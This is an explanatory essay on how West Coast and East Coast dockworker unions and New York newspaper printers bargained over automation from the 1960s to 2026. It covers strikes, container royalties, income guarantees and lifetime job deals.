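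In 2025, longshore workers with full Class A status who were paid for at least 2,000 hours averaged $236,271. But only about a third of working longshore registrants reached 2,000 hours in 2023, and the average income that year for all working registrants, Class A and B together, was $139,969. That is still very good pay for a job that doesn't require a degree.

### The strike of 1971–72

By the late 1960s the steady men had divided the union. Operators of the new cranes worked long hours for high pay, while many men who still relied on the hiring hall for work were down to about three days a week. Younger men had put up with years of Class B status, and the work disappeared as they gained full membership. Warehouse workers in another union, the Teamsters, were also packing and unpacking many of the containers, often away from the docks.

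On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshore workers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) lists the main issues as the right to pack containers and a guarantee of work or pay. Steady men and wages were also in dispute. In October, after 100 days, President Nixon obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act suspending the strike for 80 days. The men went back to work, though a fight over steady men kept Los Angeles and Long Beach largely shut until November. The strike resumed on January 17, 1972, and ended in February, after a total of 134 days on strike.

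Boyden blames poor strategy for the outcome. The union had no strike fund, so the strikers supported themselves by loading military cargo, which kept the largest companies' ships sailing at a profit. ILWU members in British Columbia had a separate contract and handled American freight rerouted to avoid the strike. Both practices helped employers keep more of their business running during the strike. Bridges also extended the truce after the injunction expired, and by Boyden's count the number of ships the strike could trap in port fell from 230 to 47.

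The strike achieved little on wages. Keesling records that before the injunction the two sides had already agreed on $5.00 an hour for the first year. For the second, the employers offered $5.40 and the union wanted $5.50. The settlement kept the $5.00 and adopted the employers' $5.40. A federal anti-inflation board then cut the first-year raise by 30 cents, which the union recovered only in 1974.

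Other demands did a little better:

- **Guarantee.** A new plan promised 36 hours' pay a week to A men and 18 to B men, whom the 1960 fund had excluded. But the union had opposed any ceiling on its cost, and the settlement limited the employers' liability to $5.2 million a year.
- **Containers.** Employers agreed to a levy of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. A federal judge ruled it illegal within months, and a second ruling in June took away more of the union's jurisdiction.
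- **Steady men.** They stayed. An arbitrator limited each of them to 22 days a month.
- **Pensions.** The basic pension rose from $235 to $350 a month, with another $150 until age 65.

The guarantee was weak at first. Weir writes that in some weeks after the 1975 contract, checks came to as little as 58 percent of the promised amount because so many men were claiming from a fixed budget. But the guarantee has lasted more than fifty years, unlike the 1960 version.

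### Two ways to judge the bargain

In 1979, Fairley judged the agreement a success because earnings had risen, nobody had been laid off, and members had "a unique degree of lifetime security". Fairley had helped to negotiate the deal, but the employment and pay data support most of this assessment.

Weir complains mainly that the agreement stopped longshoremen from running their own work, a loss those data don't measure. The old rules and the hall had let them do so, and Weir considered this the most successful experiment in workers' control in American history. The agreement put the newest and least protected men in the hold, where job actions had usually started, and steady employment later tied the crane operators to individual companies. Boyden thought the leaders bargained as if the union were weak when they could have called a strike. Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*,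 calls the 1971 strike a painful blow to the union and finds that it did little to settle who controls the pace of mechanization.

Fairley and Weir mostly agree on what happened. The critics are right that members lost control over daily work and that B men and casuals bore part of the harm, but that doesn't mean the union lost its leverage over the next contract. Weir expected the occupation to keep shrinking, but he also predicted that the remaining longshoremen would have "far more economic power per person" than those before automation, and that prediction has held up well.

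### Selling technology rights again

The union made similar exchanges in 2002 and 2008. The 2002 contract brought widespread use of new technology to the terminals. The employers say major pension improvements began with that contract. By 2024 the maximum pension had reached $97,680 a year, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *2024 PMA Annual Report*. In 2008 the union accepted fully automated terminals.

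The contract states that robotic terminals will displace longshore workers, and it forbids the union to interfere with labor-saving devices, as the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) shows. In exchange, the ILWU has jurisdiction over maintaining and repairing all present and future cargo-handling equipment, which the contract calls the "functional equivalent" of the lost work.

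Mechanic jobs may not be equivalent to driving jobs for individual workers, since a tractor driver cannot quickly become a mechanic. But mechanics worked 4.2 million hours in 2023, which was 18 percent of all longshore hours and slightly more than tractor drivers worked. They earned an average of $83 an hour, compared with about $70.50 for all longshore work.

The guarantee now covers up to 40 hours a week, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). It cost $24 million in 2023, about 1 percent of wages. Most claimants in Los Angeles and Long Beach received small amounts, but the average was $44,765 in Astoria, Oregon, and $62,481 in Eureka, California. The guarantee works mainly as insurance for members in ports that have lost their cargo.

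A union that has sold the right to automate has to oppose a particular project by other means. During an appeal over a permit for the Pier 400 terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) submitted a letter tracing the employers' right to introduce new technology to the 1960 agreement. The current contract, which runs to July 2028, keeps that right.

### Rival studies of the automated terminals

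Three of the 12 container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach use some automation. Studies differ on whether it has eliminated jobs, and their findings partly correlate with who produced or paid for them.

The employers' association cites a study co-written by Michael Nacht of the University of California, Berkeley. It found that automated terminals handled 44 percent more containers than other terminals during the pandemic-era congestion. Between 2015 and 2021, paid ILWU hours grew more than twice as much at the automated terminals as at the others. The association's fact sheet doesn't list the study's funder.

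By contrast, a 2022 report by the research group Economic Roundtable attributes significant job losses to automation. Schlarb (2022) notes in *Automation on the Docks Means Fewer Jobs* that the ILWU's longshore division funded the report.

Both findings can be true. Suppose an automated terminal needs a third less labor per container and doubles its business by taking cargo from a conventional terminal in the same port. Its hours rise by a third, but the conventional terminal loses more hours than that, so the port employs fewer people. Growth in hours at the automated terminals therefore can't show that automation creates jobs. It would help to know how much of the extra cargo would otherwise have gone to a different port.

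The employers' other claims suggest some displacement. In their 2025 report, they say modern terminals are about 50 percent more efficient and move more cargo per work hour. If that 50 percent refers to cargo per work hour, each container needs a third less labor, and a terminal must handle 50 percent more cargo to keep its total work hours the same.

The third study, the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), casts doubt on the efficiency claim itself. The California legislature ordered the study in 2020, a state agency commissioned it, and its advisory panel included both the union and the employers. In interviews, both terminal operators and labor representatives doubted that automation was more efficient. The study also found little evidence worldwide that large-scale automation had paid for itself. The operators' doubts are credible because they had an interest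 in defending the investment. But interviews can't measure output per hour, and a few disappointing terminals may be a poor guide to later ones.

So far, growth in cargo has hidden any job losses. Between 2015 and 2021, container volume at the two ports rose by more than 30 percent, while their ILWU workforce grew by 11 percent. Cargo per worker therefore rose, though busier conventional terminals may explain some of the increase.

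### Why the leverage lasted

In 1960 the union sold the rules that set how many people worked a ship, but employers still could not work a ship without the union. The new cranes needed operators from the registered workforce, so output during strikes stayed low, apart from the leaks of 1971. The docks came to resemble the version of the ten-worker example in which the machine stops when the crew walks out.

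The hiring system makes strikers hard to replace. Registered workers get jobs first, and casuals get what is left. Los Angeles and Long Beach have more than 10,000 casuals, many of whom spend years working the hours they need to register. Crossing a picket line would put their chance of registering at risk. It can also take more than a decade to qualify for the most skilled jobs, such as operating a crane.

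One contract covers all 29 ports from San Diego to the Canadian border, so a shipping line can't avoid a coastwide strike by using another American port on the West Coast. In late 1971, when the injunction had reopened the other ports and only Los Angeles and Long Beach were in dispute, Boyden describes employers diverting ships to other ports within days.

A stoppage on this coast is also expensive for the wider economy. Keesling cites a report that the 1971 strike was costing California's economy $17 million a day. More than 30 percent of the country's containerized imports now pass through Los Angeles and Long Beach. During the 2023 contract talks, the employers complained in the Pacific Maritime Association's *News & Numbers* that the union was withholding lashers, the workers who secure containers on deck, and that ships were missing their departures. Lashing made up less than 6 percent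 of longshore hours that year. The acting labor secretary helped the two sides reach a deal, which included a 10 percent raise backdated to July 2022.

Growing trade let employers save labor on every ton without dismissing anyone, and it kept the guarantee affordable. The loss of trade to other routes now looks like the union's greatest weakness. By the employers' account, the share of Asian imports that comes through Los Angeles and Long Beach has fallen from about 55 percent in the early 2000s to less than 40 percent. Container traffic on Canadian railroads grew by 7.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2023, as importers found it faster or cheaper to reach Chicago through British Columbia. The employers blame slow terminals and want more automation. Whatever the cause, an importer that already uses another route loses less when the Pacific ports shut down.

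## Atlantic and Gulf longshoremen: guaranteed income, container royalties and limits on machines

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, kept its crew rules for about five years after the Pacific union sold its own. When the ILA conceded, it won a guaranteed yearly income in New York. It had already won a container levy, which shipping lines still pay.

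### Defending the 20-man gang

A New York gang for general cargo had at least 20 men: eight in the ship's hold, four on deck and eight on the dock. In *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, Stowe reports that a federal study he directed found in the early 1960s that all 20 were busy only when they were unloading cargo and sorting it on the dock. The rest of the time, the gang needed only two of its eight dockmen. At most piers four of the other six could move into the hold, which left two idle, but some piers prohibited the move and left all six idle.

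Stowe thought rigid work assignments wasted as much labor as oversized gangs did. In parts of the port, an employer with a single car to load had to pay an automobile checker for eight hours and couldn't give him any other checking to do.

Containers became an issue in 1958, when ILA members refused to handle any that other workers had filled away from the pier. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), the employers then offered to compensate regular workers for lost jobs, but wanted unrestricted use of containers and sole control over the size of the workforce. After a strike in October 1959, the two sides kept the 20-man gang and left compensation for containers to arbitrators.

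In 1962 the employers asked for gangs of 8 to 16 men, and later asked only to cut one man per gang each year for three years. The union refused both. It struck for 39 days, with an 80-day interruption under a court order. The strike ended in January 1963 with a raise, no cut in gang size and an agreement to let the Labor Department study the problem.

### A guaranteed year's pay

The study found that nearly 28 percent of New York's longshore workers were 55 or older, so the port could shrink its workforce by attrition. In December 1964 the union's leaders agreed to loosen the specialized assignments and to reduce the gang to 18 men in April 1966 and 17 in October 1967. Members voted the deal down and went on strike, then approved it in a second vote after the leaders explained the terms.

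In return, the employers guaranteed eligible men 1,600 hours' pay a year. A man who worked 1,000 hours at the basic rate could collect pay for another 600, less any holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefits. To qualify, he needed 700 paid hours in the previous year. He lost eight hours of the guarantee for each day he was unavailable or refused work.

After another long strike, New York's guarantee rose in 1969 to 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours a week. The guarantee was 1,800 hours in Philadelphia and Baltimore and 1,600 at Hampton Roads in Virginia. Boston's matched New York's but excluded anyone hired after October 1, 1968.

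The income guarantee became a burden on employers as containers spread. In 1984 The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes* described ports paying men they no longer needed. Philadelphia's employers had just won concessions on the guarantee, and 12 shipping lines had left Boston since 1980. Boston's employers blamed the departures partly on bigger ships, which stopped at fewer ports. But a guarantee of this kind can make a port's decline worse, because when lines leave, more men claim it, and the higher cost gives the remaining lines a reason to leave too.

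### How container royalties work

In November 1960, the arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay between 35 cents and $1 a ton on cargo in containers that non-ILA workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Ships with more of their space fitted for containers paid the higher rates. The union's member of the panel voted against these rates, presumably because he wanted more.

The levy has since multiplied. USMX's *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), lists these charges:

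| Charge | Per ton | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| First royalty (1960) | $1.00 | Cash for workers |
| Second royalty (1971) | $1.00 | Health plan |
| Third royalty (1977) | $1.00 | Cash for workers |
| Fourth royalty | $1.50 | Health plan |
| Fifth royalty | $0.85 | Local health, vacation and holiday funds |
| Freight station charge | $0.25 | Subsidies for ILA container packing, and training |
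| Total | $5.60 | |

The shipping line pays the charge only once, at the port where ILA members first handle the container. For ten tons of cargo, the line pays $56, of which $20 is for cash payments to workers. Some Caribbean cargo has had a much lower rate because the full charge made it hard for lines using ILA labor to compete.

Each port divides its cash royalties among its eligible workers. If a new machine lets half as many people handle the same cargo, each gets twice as much. The royalty gives members a share of the gains from automation but no financial reason to want more colleagues.

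The original $1 levy has not risen since 1960, so inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value. Employers also later imposed a tonnage limit and kept half the money above it, according to *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, an article in Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists. The 2025 contract restored the full payment, which the magazine estimated could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at busy ports. The union takes 10 percent of royalties in dues, compared with 0.9 percent of ordinary pay, so it has a strong interest of its own in defending them.

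The union did less well at keeping the work that the royalty replaced. It still claims jurisdiction over packing and unpacking containers in its contract, but the contract also refers to "any chance of reacquiring" that work. Both sides agree that reacquiring it would require competitive local pay and no restrictive rules.

### How far the workforce fell

The decline of about a third in the 1960s comes from totals of 27,998 workers in 1960 and 18,197 in 1970, a drop of 35 percent. Those totals probably cover only New York, not the whole Atlantic and Gulf coasts, because Stowe counted 27,134 workers in New York in 1961–62, while some 70,000 men on the two coasts had joined the 1959 strike.

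New York had already lost nearly half its dock workforce before it reduced the size of its work gangs. Stowe puts employment at 51,282 in 1951–52, but 35 percent of them worked fewer than 100 hours that year. A new public agency, the Waterfront Commission, then began removing irregular workers from the register. By Stowe's percentages, the number of people working at least 1,600 hours a year rose from about 13,500 to about 15,000. Dock headcounts can therefore fall a long way without any loss of full-time jobs.

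That explanation is less likely for the 1960s, because most of the casual workers had gone by then. Containers kept reducing the need for labor after 1970. Mahoney, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1986 that the guarantee was a response to the "widespread unemployment" that came with containers.

### Comparing the two coasts

| | Pacific coast | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Union agrees to smaller crews | 1960 | 1965 |
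| Minimum crew after the change | 4 in the hold, more for cargo loaded by hand | 17 in the whole gang |
| Pay guarantee in 1970 | None | 2,080 hours a year |
| Levy on containers in 1970 | None | Up to $1 a ton |
| Change in workforce, 1960–70 | −10% | −35% |

New York's union kept its large gang longer than the Pacific union did and still lost a much larger share of its workforce, so the gang-size rule did not save the jobs. But its members still won compensation despite the delay, and by 1969 they had a better income guarantee than the 36 hours a week that Pacific longshoremen won in 1972.

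Industry and trade were moving away from New York, so its greater job losses should not be blamed on its union's resistance. Cheap container shipping let factories move away from their suppliers and customers, and *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2011) finds that this hit New York City especially hard. Trade was also shifting from Europe to Asia. After Congress deregulated trucking and railroads, it could be cheaper for a manufacturer near New York to send Asia-bound goods by rail to a Pacific port. The same shift in trade helped the union on the Pacific coast, where the registered workforce at Los Angeles and Long Beach grew by 74 percent after the 2002 contract, according to the employers' association there, PMA (2019).

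The two unions also started from different positions. The Pacific register had been closed since 1948, while New York was still cutting irregular workers in the 1950s. ILA members faced competition from cheaper southern ports and from non-union workers who packed containers inland. The bargain itself may have affected trade, since royalties and guarantees made northern ports more expensive to use.

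Comparing Atlantic and Gulf ports gives a slightly better test of whether gang size mattered. Many southern ports had no minimum gang until 1965, when the union won a minimum of 16 men in the South Atlantic and western Gulf. New York's minimum was about to fall to 17. By 1984 southern ports were thriving while several northern ones were losing business, even though the rule was nearly the same. Gang size therefore explains little of the difference, though other labor costs may explain more.

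Both unions can still stop ships, and even a small group of workers can be enough to do so. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen who control terminal gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a contract. They make up about 2 percent of the workers there, but the employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026).

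### Three days on strike in 2024

In 2024 the ILA canceled contract talks after learning that the shipping line Maersk and APM Terminals were using automated technology to process trucks without union labor, according to India Seatrade News. The union's contract expired on September 30, and the next day it began its first coastwide strike since 1977, demanding a 77 percent raise and a complete ban on automation.

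The strike lasted three days. Employers offered to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, an increase of 62 percent, and the union went back to work while the two sides negotiated over machines. A new worker who joins in the contract's last year will start at $30, less than half of top pay, and need four years to reach the top rate.

Several things favored the union. Shipping companies had made large profits in a recent boom, and they could not unload their ships without ILA members. The strike also came five weeks before a presidential election. Presidents had used the emergency procedure in the Taft-Hartley Act against Atlantic longshoremen seven times by 1968, but President Biden refused to use it despite pressure from business groups.

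Talks broke down again in November over semi-automated cranes. The employers' group, USMX, argued in *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) that most ports have no spare land and need new technology to move more cargo through existing terminals. In December President-elect Trump met the union's leaders, then wrote that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt and harm" it caused workers. The two sides reached a deal on January 8, 2025, a week before the strike deadline.

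The union's president, Harold Daggett, gave Trump full credit. Trump's support may have discouraged the employers from risking a second strike, but they made their pay offer before he gave that support, and the final contract allows semi-automated cranes.

### What the contract says about machines

The strongest clause bans developing fully automated terminals and using fully automated container-handling equipment until the contract ends in September 2030. It defines fully automated as "devoid of human interaction", so a machine that needs any human control may fall outside the ban.

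Separate rules cover the cranes that stack containers in the yard. New cranes "may be operated remotely", but an ILA operator must have "control of the vertical and horizontal movement of cargoes" when the cranes serve ships and trucks. The contract requires "a minimum manning of one operator per machine" while the cranes serve both at once. When they serve only a ship, local negotiators set the number of operators.

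Semi-automation lets one person run several cranes. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, operators lift and place containers by video, while the cranes do part of the travel on their own. Labor Notes reported that the deal would add one job per crane there too, but the contract does not change staffing on existing rail-mounted cranes.

For other new technology, the contract doesn't specify how many jobs an employer must add. An employer must "identify the new work created by the technology by craft" and propose a crew before it buys the equipment. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and finally to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The process takes about seven months, not counting the hearing.

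The union can therefore delay a semi-automated machine and bargain over its crew, but it cannot veto the machine. It does get to bargain before the employer spends money on the machine, and US law may not otherwise require employers to bargain that early. An employer that breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day to the local royalty fund. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor even though the contract otherwise prohibits strikes.

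The contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. This ban may add more to the union's leverage than the extra yard jobs do. A terminal can't unload a container ship without ship-to-shore cranes, so the ban helps limit how much cargo it can move during a strike. Yard cranes that can work with less human control are a greater risk to the union, because the staffing rule might not stop an employer from using them in a strike after the contract expires.

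### Whether the protection is full

The ILA said its members had won "full protections against automation" and that nearly 99 percent of those voting had approved the contract (*Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association...*, 2025). The employers said in USMX's annual report that the contract "establishes a framework for implementing technologies". An unnamed source told Wiseman that ports would get more leeway to modernize but would have to hire workers when they did (*U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers*, 2025).

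The employers' description is closer to the contract's text. According to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025), the union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. It kept the ban on full automation but accepted semi-automation in return for a minimum crew. Virginia's port already had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned to add 36.

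News reports disagree about how many workers the contract covers. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* gives 24,000 container handlers at 14 ports, but the outlet's earlier *ILA breaks off East Coast port contract talks* gives 45,000 workers at dozens of ports. The larger figure probably includes casual workers and people at smaller ports. A third figure, 14,500, appears to date from the 2012 contract talks. The union's total of 85,000 includes members on the Great Lakes, on rivers and in Puerto Rico.

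The press does not appear to have covered any arbitration under the new technology clauses by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that the clauses are working smoothly, because disputes start in local talks and may never become public. The union has not softened its position. In February 2026, ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) accused carriers and terminal operators of "aggressively pushing automation and artificial intelligence into ports".

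## Newspaper printers: lifetime job guarantees and a shrinking union

In July 1974 New York's newspaper printers gave up control of their trade in exchange for lifetime jobs. Most of them seem to have got roughly what they were promised. But their strike threat had failed a few months before they signed, and twelve years later their national union, which had lost more than half its members, merged into a larger one.

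### Why the first typesetting machine added jobs

For about 400 years printers set type by hand, picking metal letters out of a case, arranging them in lines and locking the lines into a page. In 1852 printers from 14 cities founded the union that became the International Typographical Union (ITU), according to *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), a history from the American Postal Workers Union's magazine.

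The Linotype, introduced in the 1880s, cast each line of type in hot metal after an operator typed it at a keyboard. Jay Zagorsky, a business professor writing in Insights@Questrom in 2023, puts a skilled operator's speed at 6,000 characters an hour, many times faster than setting by hand. Yet the ITU grew from just over 1,000 members at its founding to more than 60,000 by the First World War. Cheaper typesetting led to more pages and more newspapers, and ITU members took the jobs because every machine still needed a skilled operator.

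The printers also ran the composing room. *Recalling the ITU* (Kerth, 2024), a typesetter's memoir, describes how a printer with a union card could walk into a unionized paper, put a slip on a board and start that day if there was work. An elected union official did the hiring. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) reports that in New York even the foremen belonged to the union, and that publishers needed the union's consent to automate. One work rule let printers reset advertisements and tables that another shop had already set. *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012) reports that this rule cost the city's publishers $1.2 million a year.

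After the Second World War, publishers began buying equipment that didn't need a skilled operator. A typist could punch a paper tape that drove the Linotype, or a wire service could supply the tape. When Linotype operators at the Oakland Tribune wouldn't switch to the tape machines, the paper hired a typist named Kerth off the street in 1962. Phototypesetters then replaced hot metal with images of letters on film. Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union*, a polemic that a small Marxist group published around 1988, claims that early computer-controlled models set as much type in ten minutes as a Linotype did in seven hours. The Linotype had made typesetters faster, but computers eventually made it unnecessary to type the story a second time, because a paper could set type directly from what the reporter had typed.

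### The strike of 1962–63

Bertram Powers, president of Local 6, the ITU's New York branch, believed that only a long strike could beat the publishers. According to a Daily News chronology, members voted 2,003 to 47 to strike. On December 8, 1962, they walked out of the four papers that Powers thought could afford a strike, and within hours the owners of the other papers locked out their staff. New York went without its seven main dailies for most of the next 114 days.

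None of the struck papers published without its printers. The printers also had generous strike pay. In February, ITU members across the country voted 62,913 to 21,869 to put 3 percent of their earnings into the strike fund. But every paper except the News had strike insurance, so the publishers could hold out too. The New York Post broke with the other publishers and reopened on March 4.

Before the strike, the publishers had offered a weekly raise of $9.20, and the printers settled for $12.63. The printers did better on automation than on pay. Publishers won the right to use typesetting tape, but according to Freeman, they had to accept strict limits on it, lay no one off because of it and share the savings. The newspaper unions' contracts would also now expire together. Powers had resented bargaining after the Newspaper Guild, the weaker union of reporters and office staff, had set the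 pattern.

By 1965 the Times had promised to cut printers' jobs only by attrition, according to TIME's *Another Blackout in New York*. Another TIME report says the union won a veto over automation machinery in April 1965.

Dorothy Schiff, the Post's publisher, tried to install a typesetting computer that year. The union demanded half the wage savings. Schiff refused to pay anything while the paper was financially shaky and gave up the computer, as TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports.

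A levy on wage savings can keep an employer from installing a machine that would have benefited both sides. Suppose a computer saves a newspaper $100,000 a year in wages and costs $60,000 a year to own and run. The paper gains $40,000 if it pays no levy, but loses $10,000 if it hands over half the wage savings. If the two sides had split that $40,000 instead, each would have gained $20,000. Powers may have meant the demand as an opening bid, but in practice it worked as a ban, and the union kept the work but got no money.

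### When the newspapers closed

Zagorsky writes that New York had seven dailies when the strike began and only three after it. The decline took more than four years. All seven papers reopened in the spring of 1963. The Mirror, which was already losing money, closed that October. The Herald Tribune, the World-Telegram and the Journal-American merged in 1966 into a single paper, which lasted until May 1967.

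The strike probably hastened some of these shutdowns. TIME's *Settlement in New York* says it sped up the Mirror's closure, and the Herald Tribune returned with daily sales down by 92,000 copies and annual payroll up by $1.26 million. But radio and television were already taking advertising from newspapers, and Powers had predicted in the early 1960s that only three dailies would survive the decade.

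Zagorsky cites the closures to argue that militant unions bring automation sooner. They are poor evidence for that, because the four newspapers closed years before Local 6 let any publisher automate fully. At most, they show that a long strike can help put a weak employer out of business.

### What the 1974 contract exchanged

In May 1974 the Daily News published without its printers. Sherman calls the dispute a strike, while Freeman describes a slowdown followed by an 18-day lockout. A photograph caption in NYU Special Collections' *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out* supports Freeman on the lockout. The paper could by then print two million copies a day without typesetters, so its output was close to 100 percent of normal when only they were out.

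Less than three months later the printers had a contract with the News and the Times. They voted by dropping white or black marbles, and the count was 1,009 to 41 in favor, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. The main terms were these:

- **Machines.** The publishers could introduce any technology they liked.
- **Work rules.** Management could drop longstanding rules, and could ignore seniority when assigning and retraining people.
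- **Jobs.** The guarantee covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The publishers could shrink the workforce only by attrition.
- **Leaving early.** Anyone who agreed to retire got a $2,500 bonus, and every printer got six months' paid leave.
- **Length.** The contract ran for eleven years. Anyone who bought the News would have to take over the guarantee, as a federal judge, McKenna (1992), in *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc*, later noted.

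The Times printed its last Linotype issue on July 2, 1978.

The publishers had several plausible reasons to promise so much to a union that could no longer stop the News from publishing. The News had managed without printers for a few weeks, but that doesn't prove that the Times could have, or that either paper could have kept it up for a year. The Times had already promised to cut jobs only by attrition. Both papers also faced a long conversion, which would go more smoothly with the printers' help. And the guarantee would cost less every year as people left, while the publishers would keep the right to automate.

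Compensation was also normal in the industry. *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets* (Dertouzos and Quinn, 1985) studied how daily newspapers brought in the new technology and found that displaced workers were likely to be compensated where they had long-term contractual relationships with their employers. The way workers were organized might affect the form of compensation, but not whether they got any. If that is right, the New York guarantee is weaker evidence of the union's leverage than it seems. Dertouzos and Quinn also concluded that workers had little incentive to resist new technology, because employers did not ignore their welfare. Their paper came out a year before the defeat at Wapping, described below.

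The Washington Post made a similar deal in 1974, when the paper had about 1,000 printers for some 700 full-time positions. About a fifth took a buyout when the contract began, and the paper offered more every two or three years. About 500 printers were left when the Post retired its last Linotype in October 1980. The last printers accepted severance packages soon after their contract expired in late 2000.

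### How fast a closed group shrinks

If a share a of the guaranteed workers leaves each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N(0)(1 − a)^t

If 8 percent of the 1,785 printers leave each year, about 713 remain when the eleven-year contract ends. If buyouts raise the rate to 12 percent, about 440 remain. To stay at 1,785 with 8 percent leaving, the union would have needed the publishers to hire 143 printers a year, but the contract didn't require them to hire any.

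Headcounts from the three papers suggest that 8 percent is about right:

| Newspaper | Starting number | Later number | Implied yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily News | 975 (1974) | 167 (1992) | About 9% |
| New York Times | 810 (1974) | About 300 (about 1988) | About 7% |
| Washington Post | About 800 (after the first buyout) | About 500 (1980) | About 7.5% |

The News figure assumes that everyone covered by the New York guarantee worked at either the Times or the News. The later Times figure, from Bolshevik Tendency, is the least certain.

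The formula works less well over a longer period because a closed group gets older. At a steady loss of 8 percent a year, the Times would still have had about 34 guaranteed printers in 2012, but Sherman found only one.

### Guaranteed printers and other people's strikes

A worker with a guaranteed job has more to lose by joining other workers' strike. Reporters and office staff at the Washington Post struck in 1974 without a picket line so that the printers could keep working and not risk their guarantees. The paper still came out, and the strikers returned defeated after 14 days, as one of them recalls in CJR's *Lessons from a Washington Post labor dispute* (2019).

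When a strike began at the Daily News in October 1990, the 200 typographers were the only union members who did not join, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Even without them, over five months the strike cut circulation by 70 percent and the paper lost $800,000 a day. The owner, the Tribune Company, then paid the British publisher Robert Maxwell about $60 million to take over the paper.

In 1974 the News printed two million copies a day without its typesetters. In 1990 it kept publishing without its other unions, including the drivers who delivered it, but sold only about 300,000 copies a day. Automation had weakened the typesetters' strike threat much more than the other unions'. The lifetime job guarantee then separated the typesetters from the workers who could still hurt the company by striking.

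### Whether the guaranteed printers got what they were promised

The Times and the Washington Post mostly kept their lifetime job guarantees to printers. The Post's printers who left early had agreed to buyouts or severance packages.

Courts also enforced these guarantees against solvent employers. In a case that ended in January 1982, a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Merritt, enforced a lifetime guarantee for printers whose newspaper had dismissed them after a merger. Detroit's newspapers promised their printers lifetime jobs in 1974, according to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site. *Detroit Printers Affirm Right to Arbitrate Strike Discharges*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reports that after a strike in the 1990s, a judge ruled that the right to a lifetime job survives the contract that created it. The papers later offered about 90 of the guaranteed printers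 $70,000 each and several years of health coverage to retire, according to CWA, their union by then.

The guarantee failed at the Daily News because the employer went bankrupt. Maxwell died in 1991, his companies collapsed, and the News filed for bankruptcy protection that December. The would-be buyer, Mortimer Zuckerman, refused to take on the guarantee. The bankruptcy judge found that it covered 167 printers with an average age of 58½ and cost $9.3 million a year (Brozman 1992, *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc*). The union admitted that 108 people could do the work. The company thought it needed 95, or 40 after a modest investment.

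An accountant for the union estimated that each unneeded printer cost the paper $61,725 a year. By the union's headcount, the surplus cost about $3.6 million, half of the $7.2 million the paper expected to lose in 1992. With 40 printers as the benchmark, the surplus cost $7.8 million, more than the whole loss. The guarantee was a heavy burden, but the paper had also lost over $100 million in the previous decade and had just been through the strike.

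The union offered to give up the lifetime guarantee and cut the work to 100 full-time jobs at once and 40 eventually, with incentives to retire. Zuckerman's final offer was 80 jobs, falling to 15 over about four years, with no retirement incentives. The printers rejected it, and Brozman let the company cancel their contract. McKenna reversed that decision because Zuckerman had withdrawn the retirement offer the night before the hearing, leaving people in or near their sixties a few hours to respond.

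Three weeks later the Second Circuit Court of Appeals sided with the company. *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) noted that the typographers' workforce had shrunk by only 13 percent in two years, while other groups had lost between 21 and 58 percent. The guarantee was meant to spare the printers from cuts, and the court counted its success against them. The court did require the company to keep its latest offers open, including a plan that added five years to both age and service when calculating pensions. The printers appear to have then settled, since Christian Science Monitor's *New York Daily News Faces a Possible Union Boycott* describes the Newspaper Guild as the only union without an agreement.

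Even these printers got 18 years of guaranteed work. On average they were about 40 when they signed and 58 when the court ruled, and they were still the best-paid hourly workers at the paper. They lost the guarantee for the last few years before retirement, when finding another job would have been hardest. Money in a trust fund, like the one Pacific longshoremen had, would have been safer in a bankruptcy.

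### Members who lost jobs and members who changed unions

The ITU had 103,000 active members in 1960, by Bolshevik Tendency's count, and about 120,000 at its peak later that decade. It had about 45,000 when it merged with the Communications Workers in 1986. These totals may differ in how they include retired members, but the union clearly lost more than half its membership in about twenty years. By 2003 the Communications Workers' printing division had fewer than half as many members as the ITU had at the merger.

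Some of that decline came from members changing unions. Zagorsky reports that membership halved between 1984 and 1987, or about 21 percent a year, while printers with job guarantees were leaving at 7 to 9 percent a year. Printers without guarantees no doubt lost jobs faster, but a sudden halving around the time of a merger suggests that whole groups left together. Some of the union's mailers, who bundle newspapers for delivery, moved to the Teamsters in this period and kept their jobs.

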